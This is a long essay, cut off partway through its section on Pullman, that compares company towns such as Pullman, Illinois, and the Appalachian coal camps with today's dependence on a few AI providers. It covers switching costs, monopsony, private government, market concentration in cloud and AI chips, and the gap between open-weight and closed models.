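# What company towns teach about societies dependent on a few AI providers

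## What company towns were, and the comparison with AI

A company town is a settlement in which one firm is the main employer and owns most of the housing and services. The firm rents out the homes, runs the shop and often hires the police. Company towns grew up around mines, mills and factories in many countries during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Pullman, Illinois, which the railway-carriage maker George Pullman began building near Chicago in 1880, is among the best-known American cases. The Cadbury family built Bournville for its chocolate workers outside Birmingham, England, and textile firms in Catalonia built dozens of small mill settlements along the rivers that powered their machines.

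Writers on the left and the right have compared large technology firms to the companies in these towns, and some now extend the comparison to AI providers, the firms that build capable AI models and sell or grant access to them. Only a few providers make frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the worry that AI could become so common that people must use it to take part in society, while a handful of corporations control access. Company towns are worth studying because their history is long and well documented, and includes many cases in which residents improved their position against the firm.

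### Why firms built towns

Companies had to mine coal where they found it, often far from any existing town. Lawrence Boyd, in *The Company Town* (2003), explains the coal camps mainly by this isolation. A company that opened a mine in an unsettled valley found no houses there for its workers, many of whom came from far away. The United States Coal Commission, a federal inquiry of the early 1920s, described Slovak miners in Pennsylvania and Italians in Illinois alongside the mountaineers of West Virginia. These workers needed housing and a place to buy food, and at first only the company was there to provide either.

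The Commission's figures fit this explanation. In southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains, 65 to 80 percent of miners lived in company towns. The share was 50 percent in Pennsylvania, 25 percent in Ohio, and only 10 to 20 percent in most of the Midwest, where towns and farms already surrounded the mines. The industry and the decade were the same, so the difference has a lot to do with how settled each area was. As cars and highways spread, miners no longer had to live beside the mine, and the towns declined.

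Isolation explains why firms built houses, but not the terms on which they rented them out. Miners could usually keep their homes only while they worked for the company, and Boyd gives five days as the usual notice to leave. Many leases barred outsiders from living in company houses or even visiting them, and some let the company make rules for the roads leading in. During strikes, companies used these clauses to evict strikers.

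Some companies built towns for reasons other than isolation. Pullman was near a large city, and many of the factory's workers lived outside the town. George Pullman presented his town as an improvement on ordinary workers' housing, and in many ways it was.

### Economic, civic and informational control

Economic control is power over what people earn and what they pay. Coal companies, for example, sold miners the black powder they used for blasting at an average markup of 62 percent, according to a 1913 study that Boyd cites. An AI provider has a similar power when it sets the price of a model that a customer's business depends on.

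Civic control is power over the rules people live under. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, notes in a report on local government areas that a single firm controls in practice that the old company towns almost never had a municipal charter. They had no mayor and no elections. When a reporter asked George Pullman about forming a city government, he answered that a town with a single owner had little need to discuss who controlled it. Company policy served as law, and the company enforced it by firing people and then evicting them. The counterpart in AI is the usage policy, which the provider writes and enforces by closing accounts.

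Informational control is power over what people can read, hear and say to each other. At Thurber, a coal town in Texas, the company used a stockade, barbed wire and armed guards to keep union organisers away from the miners. The concern with AI is that people increasingly get their information through models whose makers decide which topics the output can cover.

It helps to distinguish these problems because a remedy for one may not fix the others. An independent shop nearby would have lowered prices in a coal camp, for example, but it would not have given residents a vote.

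### Exit, voice and the cost of moving

People who depend on a firm can gain leverage over it by leaving, or by being able to leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit in a 1970 book. They can also stay and complain, organise, strike or vote, which he called voice. American coal miners joined unions and went on strike, and they also quit and moved to other mines. The economic historian Price Fishback, whose work Boyd summarises, concluded that this combination of voice and exit protected miners from the worst that company towns could have done to them.

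How much a person gains from being able to leave depends on the best available alternative, which economists call an outside option. The early history of American baseball shows how much this can matter. Until 1976 a "reserve clause" in every contract tied each player to one team, and teams in the same league did not bid for each other's players. William Boal and Michael Ransom report in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* (2002) that salaries rose quickly when rival leagues appeared in 1882, 1901 and 1913. Salaries fell again, usually by about half, when the dominant league bought out or absorbed the rival. Players benefited from having another bidder even if they did not change leagues.

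People must also be able to reach the alternative. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, warns against treating the presence of another product on the market as proof that customers have a choice. The obstacle is often the switching cost, meaning the money, time and lost work needed to move from one provider to another. University professors face a similar obstacle. Their skills are specialised and the next suitable university may be a thousand miles away, so a university can let a long-serving professor's pay fall below a newcomer's. Boal and Ransom report an estimated pay penalty of 5 to 15 percent for seniority, although some of it may only offset higher starting pay.

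In AI, the cost of leaving a provider lies in the software. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes in an analysis of AI supply chains that an application built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move to another. If a small firm would have to spend $50,000 to rebuild its product for a different model, it has a reason to accept any worsening of terms that costs it less than that. The provider can also worsen the terms in small steps that each cost the firm less than $50,000 but together may cost it much more.

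### What an employer gains when workers cannot leave

A monopsony is a market with one buyer. In a company town the buyer is the employer, who can hold wages down because workers have few other jobs. How far down depends on the elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage of the workforce that a firm would lose if it cut wages by 1 percent. Boal and Ransom give the standard result:

(worker's contribution − wage) ÷ wage = 1 ÷ elasticity of labour supply

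The contribution here is the value that the last worker hired adds to the firm's output.

A made-up mine shows where the formula comes from. It employs 100 miners at $10 a day and faces an elasticity of 5. To attract one more miner, a 1 percent increase in labour, it must raise the wage by one fifth of 1 percent, or 2 cents. It must also pay the extra 2 cents to the other 100 miners, which adds $2, so the new miner costs it about $12 a day. The firm stops hiring when another miner would bring in less than that. The last miner hired therefore brings in $12 a day and is paid $10, a gap of 20 percent of the wage.

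With an elasticity of 2, the firm must raise the wage by 5 cents to attract the extra miner. Giving the other 100 miners the same raise costs $5, so the firm stops hiring when a miner adds $15. The wage is still $10, but the gap between it and what the miner adds is now 50 percent of the wage. In a fully competitive market, a firm that cut wages would lose all its workers, so the elasticity is infinite and the gap is zero.

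Elasticity also grows with time, because people can't find other work immediately. One study of American hospitals that Boal and Ransom describe estimated that a hospital that cut wages by 1 percent would lose about 1.3 percent of its nurses at once but 4 percent within three years. An employer who looks only at this month therefore has far more room to cut wages than one who has to think about the next decade. This is partly why measured monopsony power in coal towns turned out smaller than the textbook picture suggests.

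Most people who depend on an AI provider are its customers, not its employees, so the wage formula does not apply to them directly. The same reasoning applies to sellers, though. A seller can raise prices or worsen terms more when fewer customers would leave over a small change.

### Private government

Even with fair wages, Pullman's residents would have had no elected mayor. In her 2015 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson called this side of the problem "private government". By her definition, a government exists wherever some people can give orders to others, backed by sanctions, in some part of their lives, so the state is only one government among many. A government is private, whether or not the state owns it, when the people under it have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. A members' club is private to outsiders but public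 to its members, who can come to the meetings and question the officers.

One of Anderson's examples is the Ford Motor Company, which regulated its workers' home lives without needing to own their houses. In the early twentieth century, its Sociological Department inspected homes without warning, and workers qualified for Ford's $5 daily wage only if they kept a clean house, did not drink and took in no lodgers, among other conditions.

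The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a shopper has over a grocer, since either side can stop dealing with the other. Anderson answers that quitting does not remove the boss and often hurts the worker more than the firm. A worker who moves to another such employer is still under rules that someone else makes. Anderson compares calling these workers free to telling citizens of the Communist bloc that they were free because they could move to any country behind the Iron Curtain.

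Exit is only one of four protections Anderson lists. The others are the rule of law (published rules and a fair procedure before punishment), basic rights that the ruler cannot override, and voice. Anderson thinks nothing can adequately replace voice at work. Managers need some discretion to run a large operation, so written rules can't cover everything, and legal rights set only a minimum.

It is less clear whether the idea extends to customers. Anderson stresses that a baker stays independent of the people who buy the bread, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes is not governed by its provider. But the owner of a business that runs on one provider's model is in a different position if the provider writes the rules, judges whether the owner has broken them and can cut off access. An essay in The Outline made this argument about Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Google, which make rules and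 settle disputes on their own platforms.

### Who has made the comparison

On the right, the fullest version of the comparison is The Federalist's *Big Tech Is Turning The United States Into A Giant Company Town* (October 2020). The essay concedes that some company towns were decent places to live by the standards of their time, and argues that control defined them more than abuse did. Its evidence is mostly about speech: social media firms limiting political discussion, and the review site Yelp promising to highlight accusations of racism against businesses. American Affairs' *Over-Mighty Subjects* (2021) draws on the English barons of the fifteenth century instead, and argues that the largest technology firms now act more as sovereigns than as sellers. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books, also on the right, welcomed Senator Josh Hawley's warnings about these firms but regretted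 his attempt to cast them as heirs of the nineteenth-century robber barons.

Writers on the left have cared more about land, work and public services. Jacobin's *The Return of the Company Town* (2021) used the term for a planned $6 billion district in Chicago under a single corporate developer. The Roosevelt Institute applies it to firms such as Disney and SpaceX, which have obtained their own local governments. The law professor Zephyr Teachout makes a closely related argument without using the term. Her *When It Comes to Understanding the Dangers Posed by Big Tech* (2025) describes a "radical dependency" on three cloud computing firms that make it needlessly hard to switch and also dominate AI. She reports a proposal to make them serve all customers on fair terms and sell their interests in the businesses that run on their infrastructure.

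Lawyers use the comparison more narrowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech and the Regulation of Social Media Content* lists the company town as one of three possible models for applying the First Amendment to social media. Under that model, a platform would have to respect free speech much as a government must.

Third Bit's May 2026 blog post *Big Tech is Like a Danwei* extends the comparison to people who earn their living through a platform, such as app developers and Amazon sellers. (A danwei was the work unit through which city dwellers in Mao's China got their jobs, housing and food rations.) Pullman paid its workers in money, not partly in scrip as the post states. (Scrip was notes or tokens that some employers issued as an advance on wages and accepted mainly at their own stores.) The error does not affect the post's main point, that a landlord who also judges disputes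 with the tenants is hard to resist.

Scrip is now the most direct link between company towns and AI. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, planned to pay engineers partly in AI tokens, the units providers use to measure and bill model use. By May, according to Fortune (2026), Huang was giving engineers tokens worth half their salary. *You Load Sixteen Tokens, What Do You Get?*, a post by the blogger ppb1701, compares this to the coal-town store because the engineers would spend the tokens on Nvidia's own infrastructure. The comparison is loose, since Huang described the tokens as an addition to base pay, which engineers can spend anywhere, whereas scrip was an advance on the wage itself. The tokens are more like the miners' blasting powder, a supply needed for the job, except that the employer gives the tokens away.

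So far, people have used the comparison mainly to show that technology firms have a great deal of power. The history can also help us work out what gave dependent people leverage over the firm, and whether AI users have the same leverage. In the towns, it might have come from a rival employer, a road out, a union, or a court or legislature willing to act. For AI users, it might come from a competing provider, organised customers, the law, or an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it themselves. It might also come from portability, the ability to take data, settings and tools to another provider in usable form.

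## How much societies depend on a few AI providers

A person who asks an AI assistant a question relies on at least four kinds of supplier. One designs the chips, another runs them in data centres, a third trains the model and a fourth builds the application. A single firm can do several of these jobs, and Google does all four. Customers may have many suppliers to choose from for one job and very few for another.

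### The four layers

*Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers five major suppliers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of these firms design their chips and pay a manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. They rarely disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates the totals, often with significant uncertainty. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* cites figures from the research firm IDC, which show that suppliers shipped about 4 million AI cards in China in 2025. Nvidia had 55 percent of that market, and Chinese makers together had nearly 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's.

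Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion renting computing power from cloud firms in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 percent, Google 16 percent, and Oracle and Alibaba 4 percent each, according to analysts at Synergy Research Group cited in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

Those figures include ordinary business computing. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI found that Google owned the most, largely because it designs its own chips.

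Market shares for frontier models are harder to establish, but one approach is to compare how much computing power each developer uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing which advertisements and videos to show people. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud firms, some of which also invest in them.

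Revenue is another measure of scale. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put it above $65 billion by August.

Many firms build applications on these models, but the largest technology firms have the easiest route to customers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of those firms, points out that Google can add its Gemini model to its search engine. Microsoft can likewise add its Copilot assistant to office software that businesses already buy.

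### What people would lose if access ended

Frontier models had hundreds of millions of users soon after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. If one chatbot closed, most of its users could switch to a rival within minutes, although they might lose their saved conversations. AI built into another product is harder to leave, because the user has to give up the product as well. Office workers have little say over which assistant comes with their employer's software.

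Some people would lose nothing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone itself, with no signal. No provider can switch that model off. (Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favours open models, and its choice of examples reflects this.)

How much a business is harmed by losing access to a model depends on what it uses the model for. A programmer who loses a coding assistant works more slowly. A company whose customer-service chatbot runs on one provider's model has no chatbot until it connects another model. A start-up that sells an application built on that model may have nothing to sell in the meantime.

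Governments also depend on AI providers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body that tests AI models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which a provider can cut off. It downloaded the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai, the Chinese firm that made the model, could not have stopped it. Using an open-weight model removed CAISI's dependence on the developer but not on the layers below, such as the supply of chips.

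Security work may be the hardest to pause, because an agency that lost its AI tools would still face attackers who had theirs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with a later model, GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that users had not yet received, and the model turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

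None of these examples shows what share of people, firms or public services would be in serious trouble without AI. The number of users does not show this either, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may need it less than a hospital that uses one model for one essential task.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

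index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one firm's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 40 percent adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent apiece together add 400.

The cloud shares that Haranas reports for the third quarter of 2026 give this result:

| Firm | Share (%) | Share squared |
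|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 4 |
| Salesforce | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **78** | **1,346** |

The remaining 22 percent belongs to firms with about 1 percent or less each, which add at most about 20 points. The index is therefore roughly 1,360, about the same as for a market of seven equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The Chinese market for AI cards is well above that level, since Nvidia's 55 percent share alone adds 3,025 points.

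Cloud computing also became slightly less concentrated over the year. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put Amazon at 29 percent, Microsoft at 20 percent and Google at 13 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The squares of those shares sum to 1,410 points, compared with 1,293 a year later. Google's share grew, but Amazon's loss had a larger effect on the total because squaring gives more weight to larger shares.

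Dependence can be high even when the index score is moderate. The index counts Anthropic as a competitor of Amazon and Google, although Anthropic rents computing power from both. Anthropic has also agreed to rent a whole data centre from xAI, another firm in the table and now part of SpaceX. The index also measures the market as a whole, not the position of any one customer. American coal mining had many companies and would have scored low nationally, yet a miner in an isolated camp had one employer. A business that cannot afford to rebuild its software for another model is in a similar position.

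### How many customers already use an alternative

A business that already uses two models can drop either one more easily. In a 2026 survey of software developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 50 percent used both open and closed models, 29 percent used only open ones, and 21 percent used only closed ones.

The survey counted types of model, not providers, so it doesn't show how freely developers could switch between providers. A developer who uses only closed models might have accounts with three firms, while one who uses both types might have built the main product around a single closed model and used an open one for experiments. The survey offers some evidence of the second pattern, because open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

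When Mozilla asked developers about the difficulties of using open models, 27 percent named the cost of computing and 26 percent named security, privacy or legal compliance. Only 17 percent said that the models did not perform well enough. Larger companies were no better than small ones at getting open models into production, so Mozilla blamed a lack of good tools more than a lack of money. For many of these developers, then, open models perform well enough, but running them would take time and staff.

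Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, shows how fast customers can change providers when switching is easy. Google's models led in weekly requests for 51 weeks, until models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek overtook them on 3 August 2026. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text there that month were open-weight. But OpenRouter's customers are unusual, because the ability to change models is a large part of what the service offers. The data exclude customers such as a bank with a long contract with a single provider.

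### How close the leading models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. In its data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The uncertainty ranges of all four overlapped.

First place also changed hands often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it in December. Gemini 3.1 Pro went ahead in February 2026, and two weeks later GPT-5.4 Pro overtook it. Some of these leads were under one point, so the exact order is partly noise. During those months, a customer who left the top provider would rarely if ever have had to accept a much weaker model.

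Prices have also fallen. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model with roughly GPT-4's ability costs about one sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier. In September 2026, the best open-weight model scored three points below the leading closed model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and cost 60 percent as much.

Providers can also raise prices. In August DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times its previous level. Anyone with enough chips can run DeepSeek's open-weight models, so a customer could look for a cheaper host and keep the same model. A customer of a closed model would normally have to switch models to avoid a price increase.

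### How far open-weight models trail

The usual measure of the gap between open and closed models is how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap on 3 December 2026, when the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

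The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open model appeared. A measurement taken just after a big open release therefore shows a much smaller gap than one taken just before the next.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the gap between open and closed models over every day from January to May 2026. The average was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations, each using a different random sample of the test results. This standard was lenient, and when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

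CAISI found a larger gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it evaluated in April 2026. The main estimates from 2026 are these:

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability, average for January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on its release in June, overall | about 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
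| Epoch AI | Finding and exploiting security flaws, October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, 3 December | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, 3 December | 177 days |

The choice of test explains part of the spread. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored about 91 percent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 61 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. Epoch AI has noticed the same pattern and suspects that developers of open models tune them harder for public tests. If so, estimates based mainly on public tests are too low.

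Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to using any single number for the gap, because it hides which abilities a model has. Mozilla's comparisons from September 2026 support this. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, had led a public ranking for building websites. In professional office work, however, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of it, which by the usual Elo formula means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time. The difference was larger in finding several facts scattered through a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41 percent. A web designer could therefore have left the closed providers with little loss in performance, while a law firm that searches thousands of pages of documents would have lost much more.

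A government that refuses to use Chinese open-weight models has to accept roughly twice as large a gap behind the closed frontier as one that uses them. The best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the frontier by about six months. Mozilla also reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Governments can take away an outside option with such a ban, and they can also create one. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

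All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Both Raschka and Epoch AI point out that closed developers may have stronger models than the ones they sell. The omission matters little to a customer who wants to replace a product already on sale, but it matters more to anyone assessing how much power the leading firms have.

### Two readings of the competition

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes ChatGPT and Claude as "fairly interchangeable". She says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other in capability for the previous couple of years. Scores from that period support this, which suggests that a dissatisfied customer could switch to another provider. Her essay is mainly about why the companies might not stay this close.

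In 2025, the AI Now Institute focused on the infrastructure behind AI models. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, so they make long-term deals with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In the institute's view, these cloud firms benefit whatever happens to the models. They control the supply if computing power stays scarce, and they earn money from increased use if models become cheaper to run.

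Some of the ties that worried the institute have since weakened. It described Microsoft's cloud as the only one that sold businesses direct access to OpenAI's models, but by May 2026 Amazon's cloud offered them too. SpaceX and Anthropic have also entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud firms, although Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

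Leading the AI industry is far more expensive for a new developer than following closely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-5, and within six months of GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. The estimate of GPT-5's computing is speculative, but the difference is so large that even a sizeable error would not eliminate it. One way to follow cheaply is distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. The AI Now Institute mentions a widespread belief that DeepSeek did this with an OpenAI model. To the extent that followers rely on distillation, the leaders could slow them down by restricting access to their models.

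The evidence from 2026 on the models themselves fits Cotra's reading better. Several firms offer models of similar quality, and open-weight developers are a few months behind them. The institute's argument is stronger for computing power, which customers still need after changing models. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much of the supply.

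Epoch AI also illustrates where this could lead with a hypothetical in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and their use grows fourfold each year while the world's supply grows threefold. Their share then grows by a third each year, from 20 percent to 27, 36, 47 and 63, and passes 80 percent in the fifth year. Growth that fast may well be unaffordable, since the industry's annual investment is already close to $1 trillion. If it did continue, a business that wanted to leave either firm for an open-weight model would have to compete with both of them for the chips to run it.

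## Pullman: one owner of jobs and homes

When an AI developer quarrels with its cloud supplier, it may also be quarrelling with an investor and a competitor. People in Pullman, Illinois, were in a similar position in the 1890s, when one company was both their employer and their landlord. The Supreme Court of Illinois ruled in 1898 that the company had no right to own the town. A member of the US Congress now wants to split up the AI industry in a similar way.

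### What the company owned

George Pullman's company built railway cars and operated its own sleeping cars, which ran on about three quarters of the American railway network. Its town, Pullman, stood beside Lake Calumet, next to the company's new factory. According to the National Park Service's *A Brief Overview of the Pullman Story*, the houses were well above the standards of the day, with indoor plumbing and relatively spacious rooms.

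By the 1890s the company owned about 2,200 dwellings according to the state supreme court, although a company statement of 1894 gave 1,200. It also owned the streets, sewers, water mains and gas plant. It rented a church to a congregation, school buildings to the board of education and shop premises to independent storekeepers. It fertilised its farm with the town's sewage and grew vegetables there to sell in Chicago. Estimates of the town's population range from 10,000 to 12,000.

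George Pullman would not sell anyone land inside the town. In *The Strike at Pullman*, their 1894 testimony to a federal commission, he and Wickes, the company's second vice-president, explained that a single sale could have let in a saloon. They added that the streets, parks and buildings could follow one plan only if they had one owner. An elected council would also have threatened that control, and the Roosevelt Institute concludes that Pullman avoided a city government mainly because it would have been democratic.

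Pullman denied that the company governed anyone. The town lay inside the village of Hyde Park, whose ordinances applied there, and he said the company was simply the residents' landlord. But a landlord who owns every building can keep out saloons without an ordinance by refusing to rent to them.

### Annexation by Chicago

Chicago first tried to annex Hyde Park in 1887. George Pullman strongly opposed the attempt, and his lawyer, Melville Fuller, found the legal technicality that defeated it, according to the Hyde Park Historical Society. The city tried again in 1889, after Fuller had become Chief Justice of the United States. The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Hyde Park Will Come In* (2005) recounts that this time a majority of voters in Hyde Park and three other areas approved, and the old local governments ceased to exist.

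Annexation put Pullman under the government of Chicago, which now had more than a million people and was too large for the company to dominate easily. But the residents gained little influence, because they made up only about 1 percent of the city's population. The Roosevelt Institute regards annexation as a remedy that cities once had against company towns and have since largely lost.

Annexation by Chicago changed Pullman's public services more than it changed the company's role as landlord. Chicago's board of education now ran the schools. In January 1894 the city began charging the company about 6.8 cents per thousand gallons of water, up from the 4 cents Hyde Park had charged. The company did not pass the increase on, and by Wickes's figures it lost about $590 a month on its tenants' water. The company still set the rents and decided who worked in the factory.

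### Wage cuts and unchanged rents

A depression began in 1893, and railways stopped ordering cars. Pullman wrote in *For the Further Benefit of Our People*, a public statement of June 1894, that employment at the works fell from 5,816 to about 2,000 by November 1893. He cut wages so that the company could bid low for the little work available, and by April 1894 it employed about 4,200 people. From August 1893 to May 1894, the company accepted about $1.4 million of this work at a loss of $52,069, or nearly 4 percent, before counting interest or wear on the machinery.

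The United States Strike Commission, the federal inquiry into the strike, doubted that the company had taken this work mainly for its employees' sake. Its report, *The Pullman Strike*, lists other motives, such as keeping competitors out and keeping the rents coming in. The Commission put the average wage cut at about 25 percent. Wickes's payroll figures gave 19 percent for all shop workers and 23 percent for skilled mechanics, whose average pay fell from $2.63 to $2.03 a day. The company did not cut its managers' salaries or reduce the rents.

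Short hours made the problem worse. A worker named Coombs worked about half the normal hours in the year to April 1894 and earned $345.68. His rent was $15 a month, so a year's rent at that rate would have taken 52 percent of his earnings.

A critic of the company wrote about a mechanic who earned $9.07 for twelve full days and paid $9 of it in rent. Wickes corrected the story, identifying the man as T. R. Davis, a painter who had worked only about 44 hours, at nearly 21 cents an hour. The correction was a fair defence of the wage rate, but it didn't change the fact that Davis had seven cents left after paying rent.

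The Civic Federation of Chicago, a group of prominent citizens, suggested that competition should affect rents as it had affected wages. The company replied that the two were separate matters. An independent landlord might also have refused to lower the rent, but a tenant could then have moved to a cheaper house without worrying about how it would affect his job.

### Were the rents too high?

The Strike Commission found that rents in Pullman were 20 to 25 percent higher than for similar accommodation in Chicago and the surrounding towns. This comparison left aside Pullman's beauty and sanitation.

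George Pullman answered that the houses made a poor profit. He had set the rents to earn 6 percent a year on the investment, but they earned about 4.5 percent for several years and only 3.82 percent in the last two. Wickes added that most of the cheaper houses nearby were wooden, had no sewers and stood on unpaved streets.

Both sides could be right, because the company had spent heavily on brick, paving and parks. Its rents could be a poor return on that money and still be more than many workers would have chosen to pay. The Commission remarked that visitors admired the scenery, but that it had little money value to employees who lacked bread.

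A high rent matters less if people can easily live elsewhere. Pullman stressed that fewer than one third of the shop employees were company tenants, and Wickes supplied the numbers:

| Where shop employees lived | 30 April 1894 | August 1894, after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants in the town | 1,026 | 466 |
| Lodgers in the town | 1,135 | 539 |
| In homes they owned | 563 | 461 |
| Elsewhere outside the town | 560 | 871 |
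| **Total** | **3,284** | **2,337** |

In April, 66 percent of the workforce lived in company buildings. Tenants made up only 31 percent of the workforce, and the other residents were lodgers, many of them in rooms that tenants sublet.

The Commission judged the claim of free choice "not entirely tenable". It found that workers stayed in Pullman for fear of losing their jobs, because people supposed the company favoured its tenants when work was short. Wickes denied that the company had ever made living in the town a condition of employment.

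The August figures offer some support for Wickes. Work was still short, yet the company employed 82 percent as many homeowners as it had in April and only 45 percent as many tenants. This is weak evidence about earlier years, because the strike may have affected who applied and whom the managers wanted back. Even if the belief was false, it could have kept people in company houses, since a worker could test it only by moving out and risking his job.

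### Strike, boycott and defeat

A committee of workers met Wickes on 7 and 9 May 1894 and asked the company to restore wages to their early 1893 level. George Pullman told them that this would close the works. The next day the company laid off three members of the committee and called the timing a coincidence. On 11 May about 2,500 people stopped work, and the company sent home the remaining 600.

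The strike put little pressure on the company. Its main business, running sleeping cars, kept earning money, while many of the factory's new orders lost money. The company calculated that its workers lost more than $200,000 in wages in the first six weeks of the strike.

Pullman workers had joined the American Railway Union, led by Eugene Debs. The National Park Service's *The Pullman Story Part 2* gives the union's membership as 150,000, all white because the union excluded everyone else. The union's leaders had advised against the strike. They now proposed arbitration, with the company choosing two arbitrators and a court choosing two more. The company refused to deal with the union and told the mayors of Chicago and Detroit that there was nothing to arbitrate.

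On 26 June union members began refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars. The boycott threatened the company's main source of income, but it also crippled rail traffic nationwide, which brought in far stronger opponents. The General Managers' Association, which represented 24 railways, replaced the workers who walked out and encouraged railways to attach Pullman cars to mail trains, so that the boycott would hold up the mail.

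The federal government then obtained a court injunction forbidding the boycott, relying partly on the Sherman Act of 1890, which Congress had passed to fight monopolies. President Grover Cleveland sent in thousands of soldiers and marshals without the Illinois governor's consent. Fighting around Chicago's rail yards killed dozens of people, and the boycott collapsed in mid-July. Debs went to jail for ignoring the injunction. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the government's power to obtain it, as Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike* explains.

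The residents had gained neither higher wages nor lower rents. According to the National Park Service, the works employed 1,778 former workers and 559 new ones by 24 August. It also says many of those who returned had to promise never to join a union again. The company made little effort to evict people or collect overdue rent, but many families were destitute. The Strike Commission urged employers to recognise unions and accept arbitration but had no power to make them. Congress did not outlaw this kind of injunction until 1932.

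### Did Pullman pay in scrip?

The evidence that Pullman paid in money, not scrip, comes partly from the company's later court pleadings. In them, the company said it had no interest in the stores and did not let employees buy there on orders charged to it. The pleadings alone prove little, because the state's lawyers accepted the company's factual claims for the sake of argument and disputed only the law.

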